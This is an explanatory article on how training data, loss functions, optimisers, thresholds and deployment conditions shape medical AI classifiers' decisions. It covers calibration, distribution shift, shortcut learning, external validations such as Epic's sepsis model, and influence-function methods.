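# How training data, loss functions and optimisers determine an AI classifier's decisions, and how far those decisions can be relied on

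## What determines a classifier's decision

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts email into wanted and unwanted, and a hospital triage system sorts scans into urgent and not urgent. Most modern classifiers learn their sorting rule from examples rather than having a programmer write it. Developers collect example inputs, attach a label to each (the class recorded for it, which may be wrong), and run a procedure that adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs closely match the labels. The function is the model, and its adjustable numbers, often many millions of them, are its weights. Computer scientists call the procedure supervised learning, or training. In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) stress that in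 nearly all deployed systems, developers fix the weights at the end of training and later cases do not change them.

A classifier's operator is the person or organisation that acts on its output. Suppose the operator is a hospital that runs every head CT from its emergency department through a classifier, which flags scans for urgent review. Flagged scans move to the top of the radiologist's list. The hospital judges a missed urgent case to be nine times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital and its numbers are fictional, but real hospitals use such systems. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, reports a deployment in which AI cut the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull from 512 minutes to 19.

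### From pixels to a flag

The scanner stores each image as a grid of brightness values in DICOM, the standard file format of medical imaging. Software must convert that grid before a neural network can use it. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) lists the steps for one medical image set. The software extracts the pixel values, inverts images stored with bright and dark reversed, rescales each image's values to run from 0 to 1, converts them to 256 grey levels and resizes the image to 224 by 224 pixels. It then copies the grey channel three times, because the network was previously trained on colour photographs.

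The network passes these values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple bend, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. The last layer produces a single number, z, and a fixed formula squeezes z into the range between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

People often read the score as a probability. Say a scan comes out at z = −1.8, which gives a score of 0.14. The hospital has set its threshold, the score above which the system takes the positive decision, at 0.1, a low value that reflects the nine-to-one costs. The scan gets a flag. (With several classes a related formula, softmax, gives each class a share of 1.)

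A head CT contains many such images, and if a network scores them one at a time, another rule has to combine the results. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of an inspection system that is right on 95% of image patches but needs up to 30 patches to judge one object. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting at least one of 30 patches wrong is 1 − 0.95^30, or 78.5%.

### How training sets the weights

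The scan came out at −1.8 because of the weights, which start as random numbers and are adjusted during training. The training program takes a small batch of labelled scans, computes their scores and applies the loss function, a formula for the penalty on each error. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −ln(score) for a scan labelled urgent and −ln(1 − score) for a scan labelled not urgent. The penalty for a scan labelled urgent is therefore 1.95 at a score of 0.14 and 0.11 at a score of 0.9.

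Calculus then gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. With cross-entropy and the squeezing formula above, the gradient with respect to z is the score minus the label, where urgent counts as 1. Here that is 0.14 − 1 = −0.86. The optimiser uses the gradients to change the weights. The simplest optimiser subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the constant that the last layer adds to z goes up by 0.086, which raises z to about −1.71 and the score from 0.14 to 0.15. A real step changes all the weights at once, so the label on one scan also affects the scores of other scans. If someone had labelled this scan not urgent, the gradient would have been +0.14 and the step would have lowered the score.

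Thousands of such steps make the average loss small. The path they take depends on the architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of the layers, which the developer chose beforehand. It also depends on the starting weights and the order of the scans, and a single number, the seed, sets both through the computer's random number generator. Finally the developer picks a stopping point, often the moment when errors on held-back scans no longer fall. If the learning rate and the stopping point count as settings of the optimiser, two lines sum up the whole process:

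model = Train(data, architecture, loss, optimiser, seed)

decision = 1 if score(x) > threshold, otherwise 0

Here x is the scan after conversion, the model computes the score, and 1 means a flag.

### How much of the decision comes from training

A classifier's decisions do not depend only on its training. The second formula includes two things that training does not supply, the input and the threshold, and it leaves out the conversion software and the hardware, which can also affect decisions. Stadelmann and colleagues write that a model picks up all its knowledge from the training data, which is too strong if read as a claim about decisions. They add that people choose the architecture, the settings and the learning algorithm using what they already know about the problem.

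Converting an image to a model's input size can by itself cause large errors. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) compared ways of resizing the same ultrasound images for the same trained models. Padding the images to keep their proportions gave a mean absolute difference of 16.59 mm, while squeezing them directly into the input size gave 49.45 mm. Squeezing also made the models under-measure every head, because the ellipse fitted to a head compressed along one axis is too small. These models measure rather than classify, but squeezing would distort a classifier's input in the same way.

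Evidence that the threshold affects decisions comes from a commercial head-CT triage system. In *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026) ran 1,419 emergency scans from a Bulgarian hospital through the system. It flagged 119 of the 201 scans from patients with ischaemia (a stroke caused by a blocked artery) and missed 82, a sensitivity of 59.2%. Lowering the threshold from the manufacturer's default to 0.055 would have raised sensitivity to 86.1% without changing any of the model's weights. The effect on false alarms is harder to judge than the paper suggests, because the investigators entered a score of zero for every healthy scan that the system had not flagged, so a lower threshold could not produce any new false alarms in their calculation.

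The hardware and software that run a model can change its decision because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and serving software that spreads a model over several processors changes the order. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows an abdominal CT image that a model labelled correctly on the reference set-up but as a chest X-ray on two processors under other software, with identical weights. Such a flip requires a narrow margin, so it could happen to a scan at 0.10001 but not to the hospital's scan at 0.14. How often it happens to ordinary scans remains unclear. On 48,622 unaltered text questions, a medical language model gave different outputs in 25.5% of cases, but for images Wang and colleagues report only how often a deliberate search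 for tiny alterations could force a disagreement (21% to 27% of images for a small standard network). *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the version of the graphics-processor software alone altered a model's answers, even with all deliberate randomness switched off.

Many medical classifiers are also trained twice. Few hospitals own enough labelled scans to start from random weights, so developers take a network already trained on other images and continue training it on scans, a step called fine-tuning. The first formula then applies twice, and the second run starts from the output of the first. Evidence is mixed on how much of the first run's influence remains after the second. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) studied encoders that turn pictures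 and text into comparable numbers. It traced their social biases to the pretraining data and found no significant effect of architecture. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined finished X-ray classifiers. At a shared threshold, false-positive rates differed by race in 75 of 78 models whose encoders had been trained on race-balanced data, about as often as in the other models. The first result concerns associations inside the encoder and the second concerns errors after fine-tuning, so they do not contradict each other. But race-balanced pretraining data evidently do not guarantee that a classifier's error rates will be similar across races.

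When the classifier is a general language model, say one that sorts radiology reports by urgency, the instruction placed before each report is also an input, so score(x) becomes score(x, prompt). *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested the same model on each text with 64 versions of the prompt. The labels generally varied more on texts that human annotators had also disagreed about. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) distinguishes prompts that state the task and the permitted labels from prompts that state neither. In one of its set-ups, a small program searches the model's reply for a label word, and that program is also part of the decision rule.

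### Why the examples never fix a single rule

Even with everything outside training held fixed, the data do not determine the model. Suppose every scan in the hospital's training set shows either at most 2 millilitres of bleeding and is labelled not urgent, or at least 10 millilitres and is labelled urgent. A rule that flags every scan above 3 millilitres and a rule that flags every scan above 9 both reproduce all the labels, so we cannot choose between them by counting training errors. Yet they give opposite decisions on a new scan with 6 millilitres.

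*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with curves. The training points are 4→4, 8→8 and 11→11, and the task is to predict the value at 0. The straight line f(x) = x fits all three points and predicts 0. The cubic f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits them, because the added product is zero at exactly those points. The example uses arithmetic that wraps around at 19, as a clock does at 12, so the cubic predicts 9 at 0.

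These two curves illustrate a general result. With n possible inputs, k possible answers and m examples, k^(n−m) functions fit the examples perfectly. At any input without an example, the same number of these functions, k^(n−m−1), give each of the k answers. So for a classifier with two classes, exactly half of all possible rules that fit the training set flag any given new scan.

This count does not mean that every rule is equally likely to be true. Most of the rules are very erratic, and classifiers do generalise well on many real problems. But the count does show that the preference for the straight line comes from something other than the three points. In practice it comes from the architecture, the loss and the optimiser, each of which makes some rules easier to reach than others. Experience of which kinds of rule tend to succeed does not remove the need for such a preference, as Ebtekar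 and colleagues show, because that experience is also learned from finitely many examples. According to *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), one can also construct, for any training set, opposing causal accounts of how the data arose that fit equally well.

The problem also occurs outside toy examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source as the training data. The choice among them is arbitrary. The paper's ten eye-disease models were trained identically except for the random seed used in fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set.

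A standard classifier still returns a score in the gap, because its formula turns any grid of pixels into a number z, and any z into a score between 0 and 1. A middling score does not mean that the case is unfamiliar. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a softmax layer can learn intermediate values where the classes overlap in the training data, but does not on its own lower its confidence far from that data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that if a network is built from the simple bend described above, its score generally approaches 0 or 1 as the input moves far enough in one direction. Such a network is made up of linear pieces, and the input eventually stays on a single piece, where the magnitude of z generally grows in proportion to the distance.

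Pixel values have an upper limit, so no scan can be infinitely far from the training data, and the theorem describes an extreme. Milder cases do occur in clinics. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) mentions chest X-rays that are mistakenly fed to software for retinal photographs and can still receive a disease probability. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the developer of a radiology model describes how the model mistook a synthetic image of an apple for a breast implant. The developer's confidence signal did register some other unfamiliar inputs, and its system rejects inputs identified as out of scope, but the developer acknowledges that the model can be confidently wrong when an unfamiliar input resembles a familiar finding.

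### Three sources of error

A classifier can make a wrong decision because its input does not settle the outcome. Halil and colleagues note that up to a third of early ischaemic strokes show no clear dark area on a plain CT. No rule applied to those pixels alone can reliably separate these patients from healthy ones. Fresh bleeding is much easier to see, and the same product detected it with a sensitivity of 96.7%. The threshold explains much of the difference in sensitivity but not all of it, because at 0.055 the system would still have missed about 28 of the 201 ischaemia scans. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when the input does not settle the outcome. It depends on which input is used, since an MRI of the same patient may show the stroke plainly. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats the boundary between aleatoric and other uncertainty as a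 modelling convention that shifts with the chosen model and features.

Errors also arise from too little data or wrong data, such as the missing scans between 2 and 10 millilitres or false labels. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* gives the example of a language model that extracts disease labels from radiology reports less accurately in some languages than in others. More scans of the right kind, or better labels, would reduce such errors, but would not help with strokes that a CT does not show, so it is useful to distinguish the two problems. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) proposes two estimators for doing so, one that responds to noisy outcomes and one that responds to locally scarce data.

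The remaining source is the arbitrary choice among models that fit the data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, call this procedural uncertainty and trace it to factors such as random starting weights and the order of the data. By their definition, it persists even with infinite data. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025) cites a finding that differences in hardware and compilers during training changed results about as much as different starting conditions did. Retraining can reveal this variation, because the new model may classify the same scan differently.

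Jiménez and colleagues define a classifier's expected loss as the sum of noise, bias and variance. Variance is the error that comes from the particular training sample and from randomness in the training run. Bias is the error that all runs share, for instance because the developer constrained the model too tightly. Bias makes the other parts hard to measure, since common methods count it as noise. In their worked example, the model fits badly in a region where the true noise is close to zero, and the method reports high irreducible uncertainty (noise) there. So when a vendor says that certain scans are "inherently ambiguous", the problem may be the model's poor fit rather than the scans.

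### Data splits and calibration

Developers divide their labelled data into three sets to estimate how often a classifier errs. The optimiser reduces the loss on the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and decide which architecture to keep, when to stop training and where to put the threshold. They keep the test set aside until all these choices are final, then use it to estimate the error rate. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, explains that a model looks better than it is when it is evaluated on the same data used to select it, and that a large network can fit even random noise perfectly and then fail on new data. For the same reason, a test set gives its guarantee only once, because a developer who looks at the result and then adjusts the model has turned the test set into a validation set. Setting aside more examples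 for testing makes the error estimate more precise, but it leaves fewer for training, which tends to make the model worse.

The BrainScan study illustrates the difference between validation and test results. Halil and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.055 using the same scans on which they report 86.1% sensitivity, so that figure is a validation result, and they rightly call it exploratory. Even a proper test result holds only for future cases from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of patients, scanners and practices. It does not cover distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on.

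Unlike accuracy, which is a property of decisions, calibration is a property of scores. A classifier is calibrated if, among cases scored 0.8, 80% are positive. Of 200 hospital scans with scores close to 0.14, about 28 should turn out urgent. If only 5 do, the scores in that range are far too high, even if urgent scans still score higher than the rest. The hospital would notice this in its workload, because it derived the threshold of 0.1 from its costs by assuming that a score of 0.1 means a one-in-ten chance. Calibration can also fail unnoticed. D'Amour and colleagues plotted calibration curves for two of their eye-disease models, and the curves nearly coincided for the four camera types in the training data but differed markedly for the fifth.

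### What an operator can see

Like most buyers, the investigators in Plovdiv knew little about how their classifier had been built. For each scan they received a flag and a score for each condition, but the manufacturer did not disclose the architecture, the composition of the training data, the calibration procedure or the threshold. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined the public documentation of 14 healthcare AI products and found similar gaps. All 14 specified their inputs and outputs, but only five stated where the training data came from, three when the data were collected and three how they were labelled.

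Regulators' files provide little of this missing information. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised 168 AI devices in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that fewer than a fifth of them disclosed complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases left unflagged). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no demographic description of the study population for 95.5% of the devices it reviewed, although the summaries it relied on may omit material that the agency received.

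The hospital can still learn a good deal without the developer's data and code. It can record the classifier's scores and compare them with later diagnoses, check what the conversion software does to its images, and rerun a fixed set of scans after every change of software or hardware. But it needs the developer to find out whether the training set contained any scans with 6 millilitres of bleeding, or how a classifier from a second training run would have classified a particular scan.

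## Checking whether the training data cover the case

A classifier returns a score for every scan, even one unlike any in its training set, so the hospital has to check coverage by examining the data. It records where the training scans came from, compares them with the scans now arriving, and tests the classifier on the groups and periods with few training examples.

### Recording where the data came from

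The record should state which hospitals and departments supplied the scans, when staff took them, on which scanners and with which settings, and from which patients. It should also state how the developer selected the scans, who or what assigned the labels, and what share of the scans from each source is urgent. Suppose the developer supplies such a record for 10,000 training scans and the hospital sets it beside its own recent scans (all numbers invented):

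| | Training scans | Scans now arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Two trauma centres | One general emergency department |
| Period | 2019–2022 | 2026 |
| From scanner maker B | 4% | 45% |
| Patients over 80 | 6% | 24% |
| Urgent | 20% | 2% |

When two groups are each small in such a table, very few scans may belong to both. If age and scanner are unrelated, the training set holds about 24 scans of patients over 80 from maker B (10,000 × 0.06 × 0.04), and about five of those are urgent. Yet roughly one in nine arriving scans belongs to this group. The hospital should therefore test the classifier on it separately before relying on the flags. A random sample of 300 scans, with 2% urgent, would contain only about six urgent cases, which is too few for this test, so staff would have to search the archive for more.

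Many developers will not supply a full record. The hospital can then compare later scans with those on which it first tested the classifier. It would learn whether its cases have changed since the test, but not whether they resemble the training data.

### How the cases can change

Distribution shift can affect the input scans x, the frequencies of their true classes y, or the link between x and y.

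In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the probability of each class given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. This happens when the hospital buys scanners from maker B, which produce grainier images, or when its patients get older. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists new devices and changing patient populations among the common causes.

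In prevalence shift, also called label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change while the distribution of scans within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. This happens when a classifier trained at trauma centres, where a fifth of scans are urgent, moves to a department that scans everyone with a bad headache.

In concept shift, the right answer for the same scan changes. Suppose the hospital's neurosurgeons decide that a thin layer of old blood no longer needs urgent review. A scan showing such a layer was correctly labelled urgent last year but is no longer urgent, and training the classifier on more scans with last year's labels would only reinforce the old rule.

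Medical researchers sometimes use other names. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls a change in the labelling policy "annotation shift", a change of scanner "acquisition shift", and a change in how a disease shows itself "manifestation shift". When a shift is gradual, engineers usually call it "drift". Several kinds of shift can occur together, as they do in the table above.

### What a change in class frequencies does to the flags

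Take a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 1,000 patients of whom 20% are ill. It flags 180 of the 200 ill patients and 40 of the 800 healthy ones, so 180 of 220 flags are right, or 82%. Now let 2% be ill. It flags 18 of the 20 ill patients and 49 of the 980 healthy ones, and only 18 of 67 flags are right, or 27%. The model and threshold are the same in both cases. In general, with prevalence p,

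share of flags that are right = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

This share is the positive predictive value. As prevalence falls, a smaller share of the unflagged scans belong to ill patients, 2.6% in the first group and 0.2% in the second. The flags may still be worth having, because the hospital treats a missed urgent finding as nine times as bad as a false flag, which justifies flagging any scan with at least a one-in-ten chance of an urgent finding. But a radiologist who expects four in five flags to be right may stop taking them seriously after finding that three in four are wrong.

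Published results for brain-bleed software show the same dependence on prevalence. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reports a positive predictive value of 49.6% to 60.8% for unselected emergency patients. In the single-hospital study *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, 62.7% of patients had a bleed, and the investigators acknowledge that this may have inflated their predictive values. A hospital reading such a study should put its own prevalence into the formula.

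The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, which is true only if scans within each class look the same in both places. General emergency departments may see smaller bleeds than trauma centres do, in which case sensitivity would fall too.

### Comparing arriving scans with the reference scans

The hospital can test for shift before it knows any diagnoses. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to do this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. An output test compares the classifier's scores on new images with its scores on reference images, and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ by more than chance would explain. A feature test uses an encoder to turn both sets of images into numbers, then checks whether images resemble others in their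 own set more than they resemble images in the other set.

The output test was much better than the feature tests at detecting changes in the share of ill patients. But when the mix of scanners changed in a mammography collection, the output test detected 25% of the shifts with 250 examinations, while feature tests detected at least 80% unless the encoder had random weights. On chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of women to men. A hospital that watches only the average score or the number of flags would therefore miss many changes of scanner.

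Some changes of scanner do alter the scores, however, and can then look like a change in prevalence. To separate the two, Roschewitz and colleagues estimate the new prevalence from the scores, resample the reference images to match it and repeat the feature test. If the difference disappears, they attribute the shift to prevalence. If it remains, the images themselves have changed. (Their formal definition of prevalence shift holds P(y|x) fixed, which must be a slip, since the worked example shows that the chance of illness given a flag changes with prevalence. What stays fixed is P(x|y).)

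The hospital needs to know what kind of shift has occurred because the remedies differ. It can often correct for a new prevalence by rescaling the scores, but the same correction can make the classifier's results worse if the cause is a new scanner. A new scanner may instead require further training, or image processing that makes the two makers' scans look alike. None of these tests measures accuracy. They may detect a statistically clear shift that is harmless, or miss a small group of badly misread patients who barely change the overall distribution.

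### Shortcuts in the training data

A model can learn the wrong rule even when its training set covers every kind of patient. In shortcut learning, a model uses a feature that went with the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with the class. Suppose the trauma centres used a portable scanner for patients too ill to move, and 60% of its scans were urgent, compared with 15% of other scans (invented numbers). Training can then lower the loss by adjusting the weights so that the portable scanner's typical noise raises the score for "urgent". At a hospital that uses its portable scanner for routine checks, the same weights would produce false alarms.

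Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented such a case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was recorded on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. The researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on other patients from both and on the X-rays from Indiana. They measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The AUC was 0.931 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH test set and 0.815 on the X-rays from Indiana.

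Much of the network's score of 0.931 could have come from recognising the hospital. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, against only 20% of the other X-rays, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. That ranking can't distinguish between patients at the same hospital, and the network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. A separate network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from either place.

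These figures could also reflect other differences between the hospitals, including how they obtained their labels. To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test set from the two hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the other's rate, performance rose on the pooled test set but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the unequal rates caused the inflated result. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because the test there included only 39 pneumonia cases and its AUC has a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885.

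A hospital can do the simplest part of this analysis by asking the developer for separate results for each data source. A pooled result well above every single-source result is a sign that the source itself is helping to predict the label.

Newer networks have not removed the problem. Pathologists now use foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tissue images. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports an evaluation of ten such models. For nine of them, the medical centre could be predicted from the model's numerical summary of an image with 93–99% accuracy. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) scored 20 models on how far biological information outweighs information about the centre, and found that the score correlates closely with shortcut learning in later tasks. Information about the centre does little harm unless the centre also predicts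 the label, in which case a classifier can use it as a shortcut. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), classification accuracy fell steadily as the experimenters strengthened the correlation between centre and label.

Testing at another hospital does not always expose a shortcut, because the other hospital may have the same one. If portable scanners serve the sickest patients there as well, a classifier that relies on the scanner type will still do well. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and found that they relied on confounding features instead of signs of disease. They warn that good results on external data do not prove that a model relies on signs of disease. To check, the hospital has to test on cases where the shortcut and the disease do not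 occur together, such as portable scans of healthy patients.

### Testing deployed classifiers in new places

In an external validation, investigators test a finished classifier on patients from outside the data its developer used. A recent one closely resembles the hospital's own situation. The Mater hospital in Dublin uses commercial software from Aidoc to flag CT scans with a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) examined the software's performance on scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. In the last four months of 2023, the software flagged 21 of the 32 clots on the scans it analysed, a sensitivity of 65.6%.

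The software never analysed 21.3% of the eligible scans. It analysed only 37.6% of heart-vessel scans and 35.0% of scans of the neck arteries and aortic arch, mainly because the hospital's system did not send these scans to the right algorithm. Three more clots were on unanalysed scans, which lowers the sensitivity in practice to 21 of 35, or 60%. An accuracy test on scans the software has processed would not detect this failure, so the hospital should also count how many eligible scans receive a score.

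Sensitivity also seemed to depend on the timing of the contrast dye. The software found seven of nine clots on scans taken in the late arterial phase, and nine of 16 on scans taken later, when the dye had reached the veins. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance, and O'Herlihy and colleagues say their study was too small to compare the phases. Larger studies do find differences in sensitivity between types of case. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* cites a multicentre evaluation in which stroke software had a sensitivity above 87.3% for blockages in the first segment of the brain's middle artery but 69.2% in the next segment.

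The Dublin figures may somewhat overstate the software's accuracy. The investigators took the radiologists' reports as the truth and did not independently reread the scans, so a clot that both the radiologist and the software missed counts as no clot. The radiologists had also seen the software's flags. The study does show that most flags can be right even when the condition is rare. Clots were present on fewer than 1% of scans, yet 21 of 27 flags were right, because the software raised only six false alarms in more than 4,300 scans.

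The best-known external validation tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. Its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value 12%, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers the sepsis model and four other Epic models. It found that their AUCs in real-world studies varied widely and were lower than Epic had reported.

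The disagreement was partly about what to count as sepsis and when it began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 investigators said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes a later Michigan study in which the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, but 62% of the time on data from before they met the criteria for sepsis. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had acted. This shortcut improves the measured accuracy without giving an early warning.

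Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original regression formula with an ensemble of decision trees, adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis and allowed each hospital to train the model on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The new version did better at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

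The improvement is real, but its cause is hard to identify because Epic changed the algorithm, the definition and the training data together. All four health systems had fine-tuned the new version on their own patients, so the study does not measure how well it would perform at a hospital that had not. The investigators also judged both versions by the consensus definition, which favours the version trained on it. That definition counts cultures and antibiotics as signs of suspected infection, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order them could make the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues consider this possibility and note that sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced.

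The sites still differed widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory in Atlanta needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The Michigan investigators also excluded the 30.1% of sepsis cases that began in the first hour, before a blood count was available and the model could give reliable scores. Counting those patients as missed, as the Dublin study did with its unanalysed scans, would cut Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

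Some classifiers perform well on data from new sites. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, one setting of a commercial tool reached an AUC of 0.927 on data from an independent hospital. A hospital cannot infer from such results how its own product will perform, so it has to run a local test.

### Tracing a decision to training examples

When a test reveals a surprising decision, the hospital may want to know which training scans caused it. Leave-one-out retraining defines a scan's influence as the change in the case's score when the classifier is trained again without that scan.

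A tiny model makes the calculation visible. Suppose it has one weight and gives every scan the same score, and its training set has ten scans, two of them urgent. Cross-entropy is smallest when the score equals the share of urgent scans, 0.2. Without one of the urgent scans, the best score is 1/9, or 0.111. An influence function estimates this change without retraining:

change in score ≈ (1/n) × (slope of the score) × (gradient of the removed scan's loss) / (curvature of the average loss)

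In this example, n is the number of scans, and all slopes are with respect to z, the number that the squeezing formula turns into a score. The slope of the score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the curvature is also 0.16, and the removed scan's gradient is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The estimated change in the score is −0.08, which gives an estimated score of 0.12, compared with the true score of 0.111. With 1,000 scans, 200 of them urgent, the estimated and true scores agree to four decimal places.

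In a network with millions of weights, the curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight. This makes it far too large to compute with directly, so practical methods simplify it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) describes ordinary influence functions as comparatively inaccurate in models with many weights and proposes a correction.

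Checking the estimates against real retraining takes a lot of computation, partly because two runs on identical data can give different models. To measure the influence of 50 training examples on a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) trained one model on the full data and 50 on reduced data for each of 50 random seeds, or 2,550 runs in all. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues argue that, because runs vary, influence should describe a change in the whole spread of possible outcomes. In one of their small examples, removing a certain data point hardly moves the average prediction but makes the predictions of different runs diverge sharply, so a method based only on averages would miss that point's importance.

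In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid the randomness by fixing the seed and estimating how one particular model would have differed if its training data had been different. Their method traces the effect of each example back through every step of training. They removed random 1% portions of the training set of a small image classifier, retrained it each time and compared the real losses on test images with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. This is the strongest evidence that influence estimates can be accurate for neural networks. However, accuracy drops when the removed portion grows to 20%, and the training procedure sometimes needs altering so that small changes in the data have smooth effects. Tracing each decision also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

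Even an accurate influence score may not give an operator the explanation they want. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. This let them confirm that the models had learned it from those sentences, and then check whether three common influence methods ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. They also cite earlier work in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

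The hospital could see something similar if the training scans that most influenced a false alarm came from the same scanner as the misclassified scan but shared no visible sign of bleeding with it. That would point to a shortcut. A low influence score is harder to interpret. If the training set contains two nearly identical scans, removing either one changes little, although removing both might change the decision. All these methods need the training data, so the hospital would have to ask the developer to run them.

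### Why detectors miss unfamiliar inputs

The hospital wants an automatic warning whenever a single scan falls outside the training data. The shift tests described above compare groups of images, so they cannot provide one. Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the classifier itself, and treat an uncertain score or an unusual internal representation of the image as a warning sign.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither sign shows where an input came from. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs learns the features that distinguish them, and an aeroplane may have one of those features strongly enough to get a confident score. In the hospital, a calcified tumour may be as bright as fresh blood and be flagged confidently, while a faint early bleed of a kind common in the training data scores near the middle.

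They tested 14 image networks, setting each uncertainty-based detector so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images passed too. Detectors that measure distance in the network's internal representation can fail just as badly. One network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to tell cats from dogs, so its representations of the two overlapped. As a result, a distance-based detector separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

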